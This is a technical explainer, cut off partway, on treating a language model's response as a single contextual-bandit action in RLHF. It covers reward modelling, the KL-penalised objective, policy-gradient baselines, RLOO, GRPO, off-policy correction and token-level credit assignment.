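# Treating a language model's response as a single bandit action: reward-model optimisation and its consequences

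## Prompts, responses and scores: the training problem and its assumptions

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats until it draws the token that marks the end. Developers first train the network to predict very large amounts of internet text, but this training alone does not make it good at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a large model with only this first training. Asked for the US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with web text about executive orders, plant breeders and the Gregorian calendar.

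The best-known remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. It has three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on written examples of good answers. People then compare several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers now also use a newer technique, verifiable rewards, in which a check such as a unit test or an answer match replaces the learned reward model.

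In the last of the three steps, the model receives a prompt and produces a response, the response receives a numerical score, and the next prompt does not depend on any of these. In reinforcement learning, this kind of problem is called a contextual bandit. Researchers disagree about how well that description fits, and whether one adopts it affects which training algorithms seem sensible and which failures one would expect.

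### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on model responses. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The training record is a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the other response $y_l$.

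To turn such records into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95 per cent. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the comparisons:

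$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each training step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, with the largest changes when the current scores rank the pair in the wrong order.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons cannot fix their overall level. Adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and developers choose a zero point by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI shifted the scores for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero.

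As *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes, developers usually make the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They read that number at the final token of the text, once the network has processed the prompt and the whole response.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72 per cent accuracy, and those of labellers left out of training with just under 70 per cent. This accuracy is respectable given how often people disagree, but the disagreement also means that each score rests on noisy evidence.

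### Bandits and decision processes

The bandit problem is named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts, pulls one arm per round and sees only what that arm pays. Each round, the gambler chooses between exploitation, which means pulling the arm that has paid best so far, and exploration, which means trying another to find out what it pays. In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees some information before each round, called the context, and the best arm depends on it. In online advertising, for example, the system shows each visitor one advertisement and records whether they click, but never finds out whether a different advertisement would have done better. Each visitor is a new round.

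A Markov decision process (MDP) is more general than a contextual bandit. It consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, and usually a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The learner tries to maximise the total reward over a whole sequence of steps. In an MDP, unlike in a contextual bandit, an action affects the next state, so it can be worth accepting a poor immediate reward to reach a better state. Cai (2025) points out in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that an MDP without this influence is a contextual bandit.

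Language-model training fits either description, depending on what counts as an action. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the two side by side:

| | The response is the action | Each token is an action |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of a choice | The prompt, as context | The prompt and the text so far, as state |
| Options | Every possible response | Every token in the vocabulary |
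| Effect on what comes next | None; the next prompt is a fresh draw | The chosen token joins the text, with certainty |
| Payoff | One score, at once | Nothing until the last token, then the score |

In either case, the policy being trained is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. This bandit is unusual because it has so many arms, or possible responses. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) calculated that a sentence of twenty tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{94}$ possible outputs, of which the learner tries one. No learner can pull each arm even once, so learning depends on generalising from one response's score to similar responses, and on starting from a model that already writes passable ones.

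### The objective

Training does not maximise the score alone. The standard objective subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model, which is the model that training starts from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $r$ the reward model. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and reference model. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made a response a thousand times more probable than under the reference model, that response must score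 about 0.7 points higher to offset the penalty, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. When $\beta$ is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and as $\beta$ grows, the best policy approaches the reference model.

There are two common reasons for the penalty. The first is that people mostly compared responses from models close to the reference model, so the reward model's training data contains little text of a very different kind. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* presents the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the samples that the reward model learned from. The second is variety, which Cai stresses, because without the penalty the policy would concentrate its probability on a few top-scoring responses.

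Developers usually optimise this objective with policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of sampled responses that scored better than expected.

### What the formulation takes for granted

The bandit description comes with five assumptions.

- Prompts do not depend on earlier responses. The training program draws each prompt from a fixed collection, so nothing the model writes can alter what it faces next.
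- One number covers the whole response. An answer with a single false sentence gets one score, and the score carries no sign of where the fault lies.
- Feedback comes only for responses that the policy sampled. If the policy never produces a better answer, training gets no signal that one exists.
- The score function stays fixed during optimisation. The same prompt and response earn the same score at the start and at the end.
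- The score stands in for true worth, the quality that people wanted the number to measure.

All but the last of these assumptions describe design choices in the training program, which developers could change. The last, that the score tracks true worth, is an empirical claim that design choices can't settle. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2017 that all the earlier work they knew of on this kind of problem treated the score as exactly the thing to optimise, which they thought "highly unrealistic". In the crowd-sourced translation ratings they analysed, a translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from a single rater. A reward model removes that sort of randomness, but it gives a response it overrates the same inflated score every time, and the optimiser can exploit this consistent error. Lambert accordingly calls the reward signal "at best a proxy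 objective".

### Two loops, one cheap and one costly

Scoring a response with a reward model takes a little computing time, whereas a pull in the gambler's problem costs money and a bad choice in advertising wastes a visitor. RLHF therefore has two loops that run at very different speeds.

The inner loop draws a prompt, samples a response, gets a score from the fixed reward model and updates the policy, all without human involvement. Ouyang and colleagues ran theirs on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The program can also sample and score many responses to one prompt, whereas a translator's customer would not rate so many translations. Training is therefore no longer limited to one response per prompt, though only sampled responses get scores.

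The outer loop gathers new human comparisons, each of which takes somebody's time, and refits the reward model. In principle the two loops alternate, with people judging what the latest policy writes, but in practice the outer loop may rarely run. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from models fine-tuned on written examples, and only some from policies that had already trained against a reward model. Each refit also changes the payoffs, which breaks the assumption of a fixed score function. Kaufmann and colleagues report that policy-gradient methods have coped with this without modification.

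The word "bandit" has a different meaning in each loop. Kaufmann and colleagues use it for the outer loop, where the learner offers at least two responses and finds out which one a person prefers. The literature calls this set-up a duelling bandit. The InstructGPT team uses it for the inner loop, where the learner gives one response and receives one number. Exploration in the inner loop means finding responses that a known scorer rates highly. In the outer loop, it means directing scarce human attention to the responses that would reveal most about what people want, including some that are probably bad.

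### From machine translation to InstructGPT

Machine translation researchers studied learning from a single score per output years before chatbots made the problem prominent. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) imagined a user who rates a translation but never supplies a correct one. Their algorithm samples a translation, receives a loss between 0 and 1, and shifts the model's weights away from that translation's features, with a larger shift for a higher loss. They tested it by adapting a system built from European Parliament proceedings to news commentary, where it re-ranked its own candidate translations. They simulated the feedback with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation that the learner never saw. The unadapted system reached a BLEU score of 0.258, the bandit learner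 0.271, and a system trained on full translations from the news domain 0.285, so learning from one number per sentence closed a little under half of the gap.

Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the approach to neural networks. In the same year, Nguyen and colleagues used a bandit protocol in which the system receives a sentence, translates it and gets one rating back. But they described writing the translation as an MDP in which each word is an action, and they trained a second network, a critic, to predict the finished translation's rating from a partial translation. They wanted the critic because updates based on sampled ratings alone varied too much for stable training.

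Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, supplied most of what was still missing. They replaced the rating with a reward model fitted to human choices, started the policy as a copy of a pretrained language model, and added the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ for drifting from it. In one version they kept collecting human choices during training and periodically refitted the reward model. Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between the translation systems and RLHF for large language models.

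InstructGPT brought the method into general use. Labellers preferred the responses of its largest version to those of the original GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues call their training environment "a bandit environment". It presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), nevertheless applies the KL penalty to each token and uses a value function, a network that estimates from the text so far how much reward is still to come. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this arrangement, with the score usually arriving at the end of the response and the penalty spread over the tokens.

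The token-by-token penalty is consistent with treating the response as a single bandit action. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the per-token penalties add up to exactly the penalty in the objective above. The value function is harder to reconcile with this view. If the response is one action, there are no intermediate steps to evaluate and a single expected score per prompt should be enough, whereas if each token is an action, a good estimate at every step could show which tokens contributed to the score.

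## The case for treating the whole response as one action

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that RLHF does not need PPO's token-by-token value estimates. The reward model scores only finished responses, so they proposed treating each whole response as one action and training with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992.

### How a sequence of tokens becomes one choice

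The argument starts from the fact that in the token-level MDP, where each token is an action, the chosen token is always added to the text. A robot or a chess program has to react to events as they happen, because a wheel may slip or an opponent may make a surprising move. A language model faces no such events while it writes a single response. Each state consists only of the prompt and the tokens chosen so far, so the prompt and the response together determine every state along the way.

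The reward is just as simple. Only the last token earns a score, and developers do not discount later rewards in this setting, so the total reward for the episode is the score of the finished response. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the resulting equality as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

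where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$ and $a_t$ is the token itself. The left side is the bandit's expected score and the right side is the MDP's expected total reward. The KL penalty leaves the equality intact, since it comes to the same total either way.

Both formulations also allow the same policies. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

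so a network that assigns probabilities to tokens already assigns one to every possible response. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that the MDP shrinks to two states, the prompt and the finished response. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, reason in the same way and call the entire token sequence a single "arm".

Collapsing the episode into one action therefore leaves the objective, the best policy and the exact gradient unchanged. Either formulation could still give better estimates of that gradient from a limited number of responses. A value function makes the estimates less noisy but adds a systematic error wherever its predictions are wrong. Researchers accepted that error in robotics and games, where networks start from random weights and a few noisy updates can ruin them. A language model enters RLHF after pretraining and fine-tuning, and at each step it puts most of its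 probability on a handful of tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore expected noise to matter less, and in their experiments REINFORCE-style methods did better than PPO.

Treating the response as one action also saves memory, because it removes the need for a value function. PPO keeps up to four large networks loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Gao and colleagues think it is odd to fine-tune models with billions of parameters using PPO, which was designed to train two-layer networks from scratch on control tasks.

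Many theorists have since adopted the bandit formulation. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) derives it for verifiable rewards. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) uses it to study REINFORCE, then presents PPO and GRPO, a method described below, as responses to REINFORCE's difficulties. Theorists like the formulation partly because it is easy to analyse, so its popularity is weak evidence that it trains better models. Some papers also state its limits. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to "single-turn" fine-tuning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) calls the problem "the simplified setting of a contextual bandit" and points out that in a live conversation the next state depends on the person's reply.

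### From the expected score to a gradient

To improve the policy, the training program needs to know how the expected score changes when it changes the network's weights, written $\theta$. For a single prompt $x$, the expected score is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The reward model stays fixed, so only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Differentiating gives

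$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody could compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible responses. The way round the problem is an identity that follows from the chain rule. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and therefore $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this into the sum gives

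$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Each term is now weighted by the probability of its response, so the sum is an average over responses drawn from the policy. The program can estimate this average by drawing a few responses, multiplying the score of each by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. It also draws prompts at random to cover the whole collection.

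The reward model enters this formula only as a number, so the program never has to differentiate it. This helps because text is discrete. No token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog", so one cannot change a response by a tiny amount and measure the effect on the score. Gao and colleagues note that the method only requires querying the reward function, not knowing its form. The number could come from a neural network, a unit test or a person.

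The update raises or lowers the log-probabilities of all the response's tokens together, with the same multiplier for each. It takes only a few lines of code.

Lambert does the same derivation for a general MDP, in which the environment may respond at random. The log-probability of an episode then includes a term for the environment's transitions, but that term does not depend on the network's weights, so its gradient is zero. REINFORCE would therefore still be correct on average if, say, a search engine returned unpredictable results halfway through a response. The gradient formula does not require deterministic transitions, though they do justify describing the response as one choice.

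### A worked example

Suppose a policy can give only three responses to a prompt. It writes A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 4, so the expected score is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.6$.

Let the policy store one adjustable number $z$, called a logit, for each response, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of the expected score with respect to each logit then has a simple form:

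$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

A step of size 1 adds each gradient to its logit.

| Response | Probability | Score | Gradient | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | −0.36 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The expected score rises from 1.6 to about 1.81. C's score is six times as far above the average as B's, but its gradient is only twice as large because the policy rarely writes C.

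This calculation uses the scores of all three responses, whereas a real training program has scores only for the responses it samples. Suppose it samples A. The gradient of A's log-probability with respect to the three logits is (0.4, −0.3, −0.1), and multiplying by A's score of 1 leaves it unchanged. The program therefore makes A more likely, although A is the worst of the three. If it samples C, the estimate is (−2.4, −1.2, 3.6), which points the right way but is far too large. The estimates average out to the gradients in the table when weighted by how often each response comes up. But their total variance over the three logits is 3.0, while the squared length of the true gradient is only 0.2, so a program that relied on single samples would mostly be correcting errors from its earlier updates.

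### Why subtracting a baseline is harmless

A better multiplier is the advantage, the score minus a baseline. Subtracting a baseline $b$ changes the expected gradient by the following amount, apart from its sign:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

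The first equality uses the log-derivative identity again, and the last step holds because probabilities sum to one. Making one response more likely takes probability away from others, so the same bonus for every response cannot favour any of them.

The proof requires the baseline $b$ to be independent of the sampled response given the prompt. The baseline can depend on the prompt or on other responses to the same prompt. If it were the response's own score, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

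The KL penalty contains the policy's own log-probability, which depends on the weights, so differentiating the full objective produces an extra term. That term is $-\beta$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi$, which is zero by the same identity. The program can therefore subtract the penalty from the score and treat the result as a number that doesn't depend on the weights.

In the three-response example, a baseline equal to the expected score, 1.6, cuts the variance from 3.0 to 0.62. Sampling A now gives an advantage of −0.6, which correctly makes A less likely.

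The expected score is a natural baseline, but it is not quite the best one. Writing $g$ for the gradient of the log-probability, Han and Hu restate an earlier result that the variance is lowest at

$$b^{*} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\lVert g \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g \rVert^2\big]}$$

The best baseline is an average score that gives more weight to responses with large gradients. In the example it is 2.18, and it reduces the variance further, to 0.44. Han and Hu expect the best baseline to lie above the mean in language-model training too, because longer responses have larger gradients, since they contain more tokens, and in practice often score higher. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not measure how much the difference matters. The best baseline also varies from prompt to prompt, so estimating it would take several responses to each one.

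### REINFORCE and the leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE with a baseline applies the formula from the last two steps. It samples a response, subtracts the baseline from its score, and multiplies the result by the gradient of the response's log-probability. Ahmadian and colleagues first use the average of all scores seen so far in training as the baseline. This average takes almost no computation, but it combines scores from different prompts.

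Using one baseline for all prompts is a particular problem with a learned reward model, because the general level of its scores is arbitrary and can vary between prompts. If responses to one prompt score around 8 while the overall average is 3, every sampled response to that prompt, good or bad, gets a large positive advantage. The effects of this offset on the gradient cancel on average, as the proof shows, but with few samples they add a lot of noise.

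REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) removes this problem by sampling several responses to the same prompt. The baseline for each response is the average score of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Any constant that the reward model adds to all the scores for a prompt now cancels exactly. Wouter Kool, Herke van Hoof and Max Welling proposed the estimator in 2019 in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* The baseline doesn't need a second network to predict it, though sampling more responses per prompt takes time. Each baseline leaves out the response's own score, so the proof above applies without change.

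Han and Hu show that subtracting the average of the whole group, including the response itself, only multiplies the gradient estimate by $(G-1)/G$, even though including the response seems to break the independence condition. With four responses, the factor is three quarters. A slightly larger step size compensates for the smaller estimate.

REBEL, an algorithm by Gao and colleagues, also uses pairs of responses, but it adjusts the policy so that the change in the log-odds between two responses matches the difference between their scores, multiplied by a step size. In the three-response example, C starts out one sixth as likely as A and scores 3 points more. With a step size of 0.1, REBEL would aim to raise the log-odds of C against A by 0.3, which would make C a little less than a quarter as likely as A. The loss uses only the probabilities and scores of whole responses, and the prompt's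 constant cancels here too. Gao and colleagues prove that the natural policy gradient, a refinement of REINFORCE that measures step size by how much the probabilities change, is an approximate version of REBEL.

### GRPO and the standard deviation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It also compares responses within a group, but it divides by the standard deviation of their scores:

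$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Take four responses with scores of 1, 1, 2 and 4. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is about 1.22.

| Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| 1 | 2.33 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.63 |

Within this group, each GRPO advantage is about 0.61 times the RLOO advantage, so both methods favour the same responses in the same proportions. The factor differs from prompt to prompt, so the division changes how much influence each prompt has on the policy.

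One effect is that the scale of the scores no longer matters. If the scores were 10, 10, 20 and 40, the RLOO advantages would be ten times larger and the GRPO advantages would stay the same. This helps when the spread of scores varies between prompts for no good reason, but it discards information about how much better one response is than another. For scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, the GRPO advantages are −0.58 for the first three responses and 1.73 for the last. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer a response with a lead of 0.01 points only 50.25 per cent of the time, yet GRPO gives it a slightly larger advantage than the response that scored 4 in the table. When a reward model's scores are nearly tied, dividing by the standard deviation can therefore produce a full-sized update from noise.

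With verifiable rewards, which are usually 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Suppose the program samples eight responses. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles every advantage. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples them and gives the correct response an advantage of 2.65. The division also triples the advantages if seven are correct.

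Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective, because the baseline proof covers only subtraction. For large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, the division multiplies a prompt's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct response. This factor is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so, ignoring its other features, GRPO maximises that function instead of $p$. A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") drops the division for this reason, and Han and Hu describe it as practically equivalent to RLOO. Lambert sees a drawback in dropping it, since the model may have the most to learn from a hard prompt with a single correct response among many failures.

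If all the scores in a group are equal, every deviation from the mean is zero, so the scores don't change the policy. This is true whether all eight responses are perfect or all eight are useless, and the time spent sampling them is wasted. Strictly, GRPO's formula then divides zero by zero, which programs commonly avoid by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Equal scores are often a problem on hard tasks, since a model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of failing all eight attempts. The KL penalty can still change the policy, because GRPO applies it separately from the advantage. RLOO subtracts the penalty from the scores first, so responses with equal reward-model scores may still have different advantages.

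GRPO also takes the importance ratio and clipping from PPO. The importance ratio is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Developers often take between one and four gradient steps on each batch of responses. On the first step the two policies are the same, so the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. After that the policies differ, and with a typical clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving updates once its probability has risen by more than 20 per cent. GRPO therefore mixes the two formulations, using one advantage for the whole response but a separate ratio for each token. The original version also divides by the length of the response, which has side effects.

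### How much the advantage adds

In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this machinery matters by starting with almost none of it. Their simplest version samples one response to each of 32 problems, gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and uses that reward as the multiplier, with no baseline. They trained three models of roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and measured how often the first response to a new problem was correct.

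On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 0.00 to 0.45 for the Qwen model, from 0.02 to 0.46 for LLaMA and from 0.00 to 0.60 for OLMo. These gains probably overstate how much mathematics the models learned. The same Qwen model started at 0.22 on MATH, a harder set, so its initial zero on GSM8K suggests that it was not giving answers in the expected format. On MATH, accuracy rose by only 0.05 for Qwen and 0.18 for LLaMA, and did not improve for OLMo.

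Xie and colleagues then added GRPO's advantage. They sampled eight responses to each problem but updated the model only on the first, using the other seven just to calculate its advantage. This improved accuracy on new problems by between 0.00 and 0.10, depending on the model and dataset. Going from one response to 64 improved it more, by between 0.04 and 0.17. They conclude that the choice of advantage is not a central concern.

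The experiment supports the bandit formulation by showing that a bare version of it can learn, but its setting makes a baseline easier to do without. As Xie and colleagues note, a verifiable reward of 1 means that no other response could have scored higher. A reward model's score of 4 doesn't show this, because other responses to the same prompt might score 3 or 9. Results from small models with rewards of 0 or 1 are weak evidence that baselines matter little in RLHF.

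### When the sampler differs from the trained model

The proof about baselines assumes that the program samples responses from the same policy it differentiates. Large training systems rarely meet this condition exactly. They generate text with software built for speed and compute gradients with different software, and the two can give slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that the order of addition can change the result in a four-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Systems that sample and train at the same time also use responses from slightly outdated versions of the policy. Some coding tasks last for hours or days, and the policy can change considerably in that time.

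Marek and Ryabinin show why such small differences can do harm. If every response earned a reward of 1, there would be nothing to learn, and the average update would be zero if the sampler's policy matched the trained model's. With a mismatch, the average update pulls the trained model towards the sampler. The sampler then receives the new weights, with the same numerical bias, and the error grows from step to step, which they call "drift". They tested this by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on Countdown, a number puzzle, while slightly disturbing the sampler's weights. Training was least stable with rewards of 0 and 1 and most stable when they subtracted the group's average. So in large systems, a baseline can affect the direction of the average update as well as its noise.

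The standard correction is to multiply each update by the importance ratio. For a whole response, this ratio is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1 per cent more likely under the trained model than under the sampler, the ratio for the response is about 21,000, and that response will outweigh the rest of the batch. Correcting each token separately avoids such extremes, but Han and Hu point out that it gives the exact gradient of a different, approximate objective. In either case, developers usually cap or clip the ratios to reduce noise. The average of the corrected gradients is then no longer zero, so adding a constant to every score changes the update.

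Marek and Ryabinin's remedy is score centering, where "score" means the gradient of a log-probability, not the reward model's output. For each token, the method subtracts the average score over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the sampler's probabilities. This cancels the drift without using a ratio. In practice, recording the sampler's 128 most likely tokens at each position was enough. On a 30-billion-parameter model, plain policy gradients performed about as well as the corrected methods when the sampler's precision was only slightly reduced, but score centering did better than the others as precision fell further.

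Han and Hu work out when the two kinds of subtraction duplicate each other. If the correction applies to the whole response, subtracting the group's average score is enough. The scores' deviations from their average sum to zero, so subtracting the same vector from every response's gradient makes no difference. If the correction applies token by token and developers cap the ratios, the quantity to subtract varies between responses and does not cancel. Using the group average alone then leaves a bias, so they recommend adding score centering. Treating the response as a single action makes the theory simpler here, but the enormous ratios make this approach harder to use with long responses.

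### Which methods large training runs use

Marek and Ryabinin list PPO, GRPO and two relatives of GRPO, DAPO and IcePop, as typical algorithms for training large language models. Lambert reports that DeepSeek used GRPO for its V3 and R1 models. R1, which appeared in January 2025, did much to popularise the method for training models to reason.

He also describes two newer methods from organisations that train large mixture-of-experts models. These models activate only part of the network for each token and are prone to unstable ratios. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) keeps GRPO's advantage but computes one ratio for the whole response, on the grounds that the correction should match the unit that receives the reward. To stop the ratio growing too large, it takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, so the 21,000 in the example above becomes 1.01. Clipped importance sampling policy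 optimisation (CISPO) keeps a ratio for each token but caps it so that every token still contributes to the update.

These methods all keep GRPO's single advantage per response and differ mainly in how they handle the mismatch between the sampler and the trained model. The major open-source training frameworks now include a cap on the ratio between the probabilities the two assign. Lambert adds that many leading laboratories have "quietly" reported using score centering, but he does not name them.

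## The case for treating each token as an action

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, although some tokens matter far more than others. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two explanations of how solar panels work. Both begin with "PV cells", but one then describes cells that absorb sunlight during the day, and the other describes cells that discharge "mystical energy" from moonbeams. If the second explanation scores below the baseline, GRPO's update makes "PV cells" less likely along with "moonbeams". The main reason for treating each token as an action is credit assignment, which means dividing a score among the choices that led to it.

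In the token-level MDP, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and only the last token earns a reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that developers usually set the discount factor to 1. A smaller factor would give early tokens less credit simply for being early. At 0.99, a token 500 places before the end would receive less than 1 per cent of the reward.

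### A value for every prefix

A value function gives the reward that a policy can expect from a given state onwards. Leaving the KL penalty aside for the moment, the value of a prefix is the average score of the responses that the policy would write from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(x,y) \mid s_t\,\big]$$

The advantage of a token is the expected reward after choosing it minus the expected reward before the choice. In the token-level MDP the next state is certain and nothing arrives before the end, so this is just a difference between two values:

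$$A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

After the last token, the score $r(x,y)$ replaces $V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$. If we add up the advantages of all the tokens in a response, the intermediate values cancel and leave $r(x,y) - V^{\pi}(x)$. This is the advantage of the whole response in the bandit formulation, with the expected score as its baseline, so the token-level view divides the bandit advantage among the individual tokens.

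Xiao and colleagues measured how this total builds up. They took 1,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and cut both responses in each pair at various points. A language model then wrote several continuations from each cut, and a reward model scored the results. The gap between the preferred and the rejected response appeared early, grew as the prefixes got longer, and then levelled off, so on average the later tokens made little difference to which response was better. This is good evidence that some positions matter more than others. But the result is an average over general requests, and an error in the last line can still make a proof or a program fail. Any errors in the reward model also affect the measurement.

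Sampling continuations at every token would take far too much compute during training. Sampling eight at each position of a 500-token response would require generating 4,000 extra pieces of text. Developers instead train a network to predict the value of a prefix, so the quality of credit assignment depends on how accurate those predictions are.

### Generalised advantage estimation

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out how far to rely on such a network. They were training simulated robots to walk, where an action's effect on the reward may come much later. Their method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), starts from the change in predicted reward at each step:

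$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

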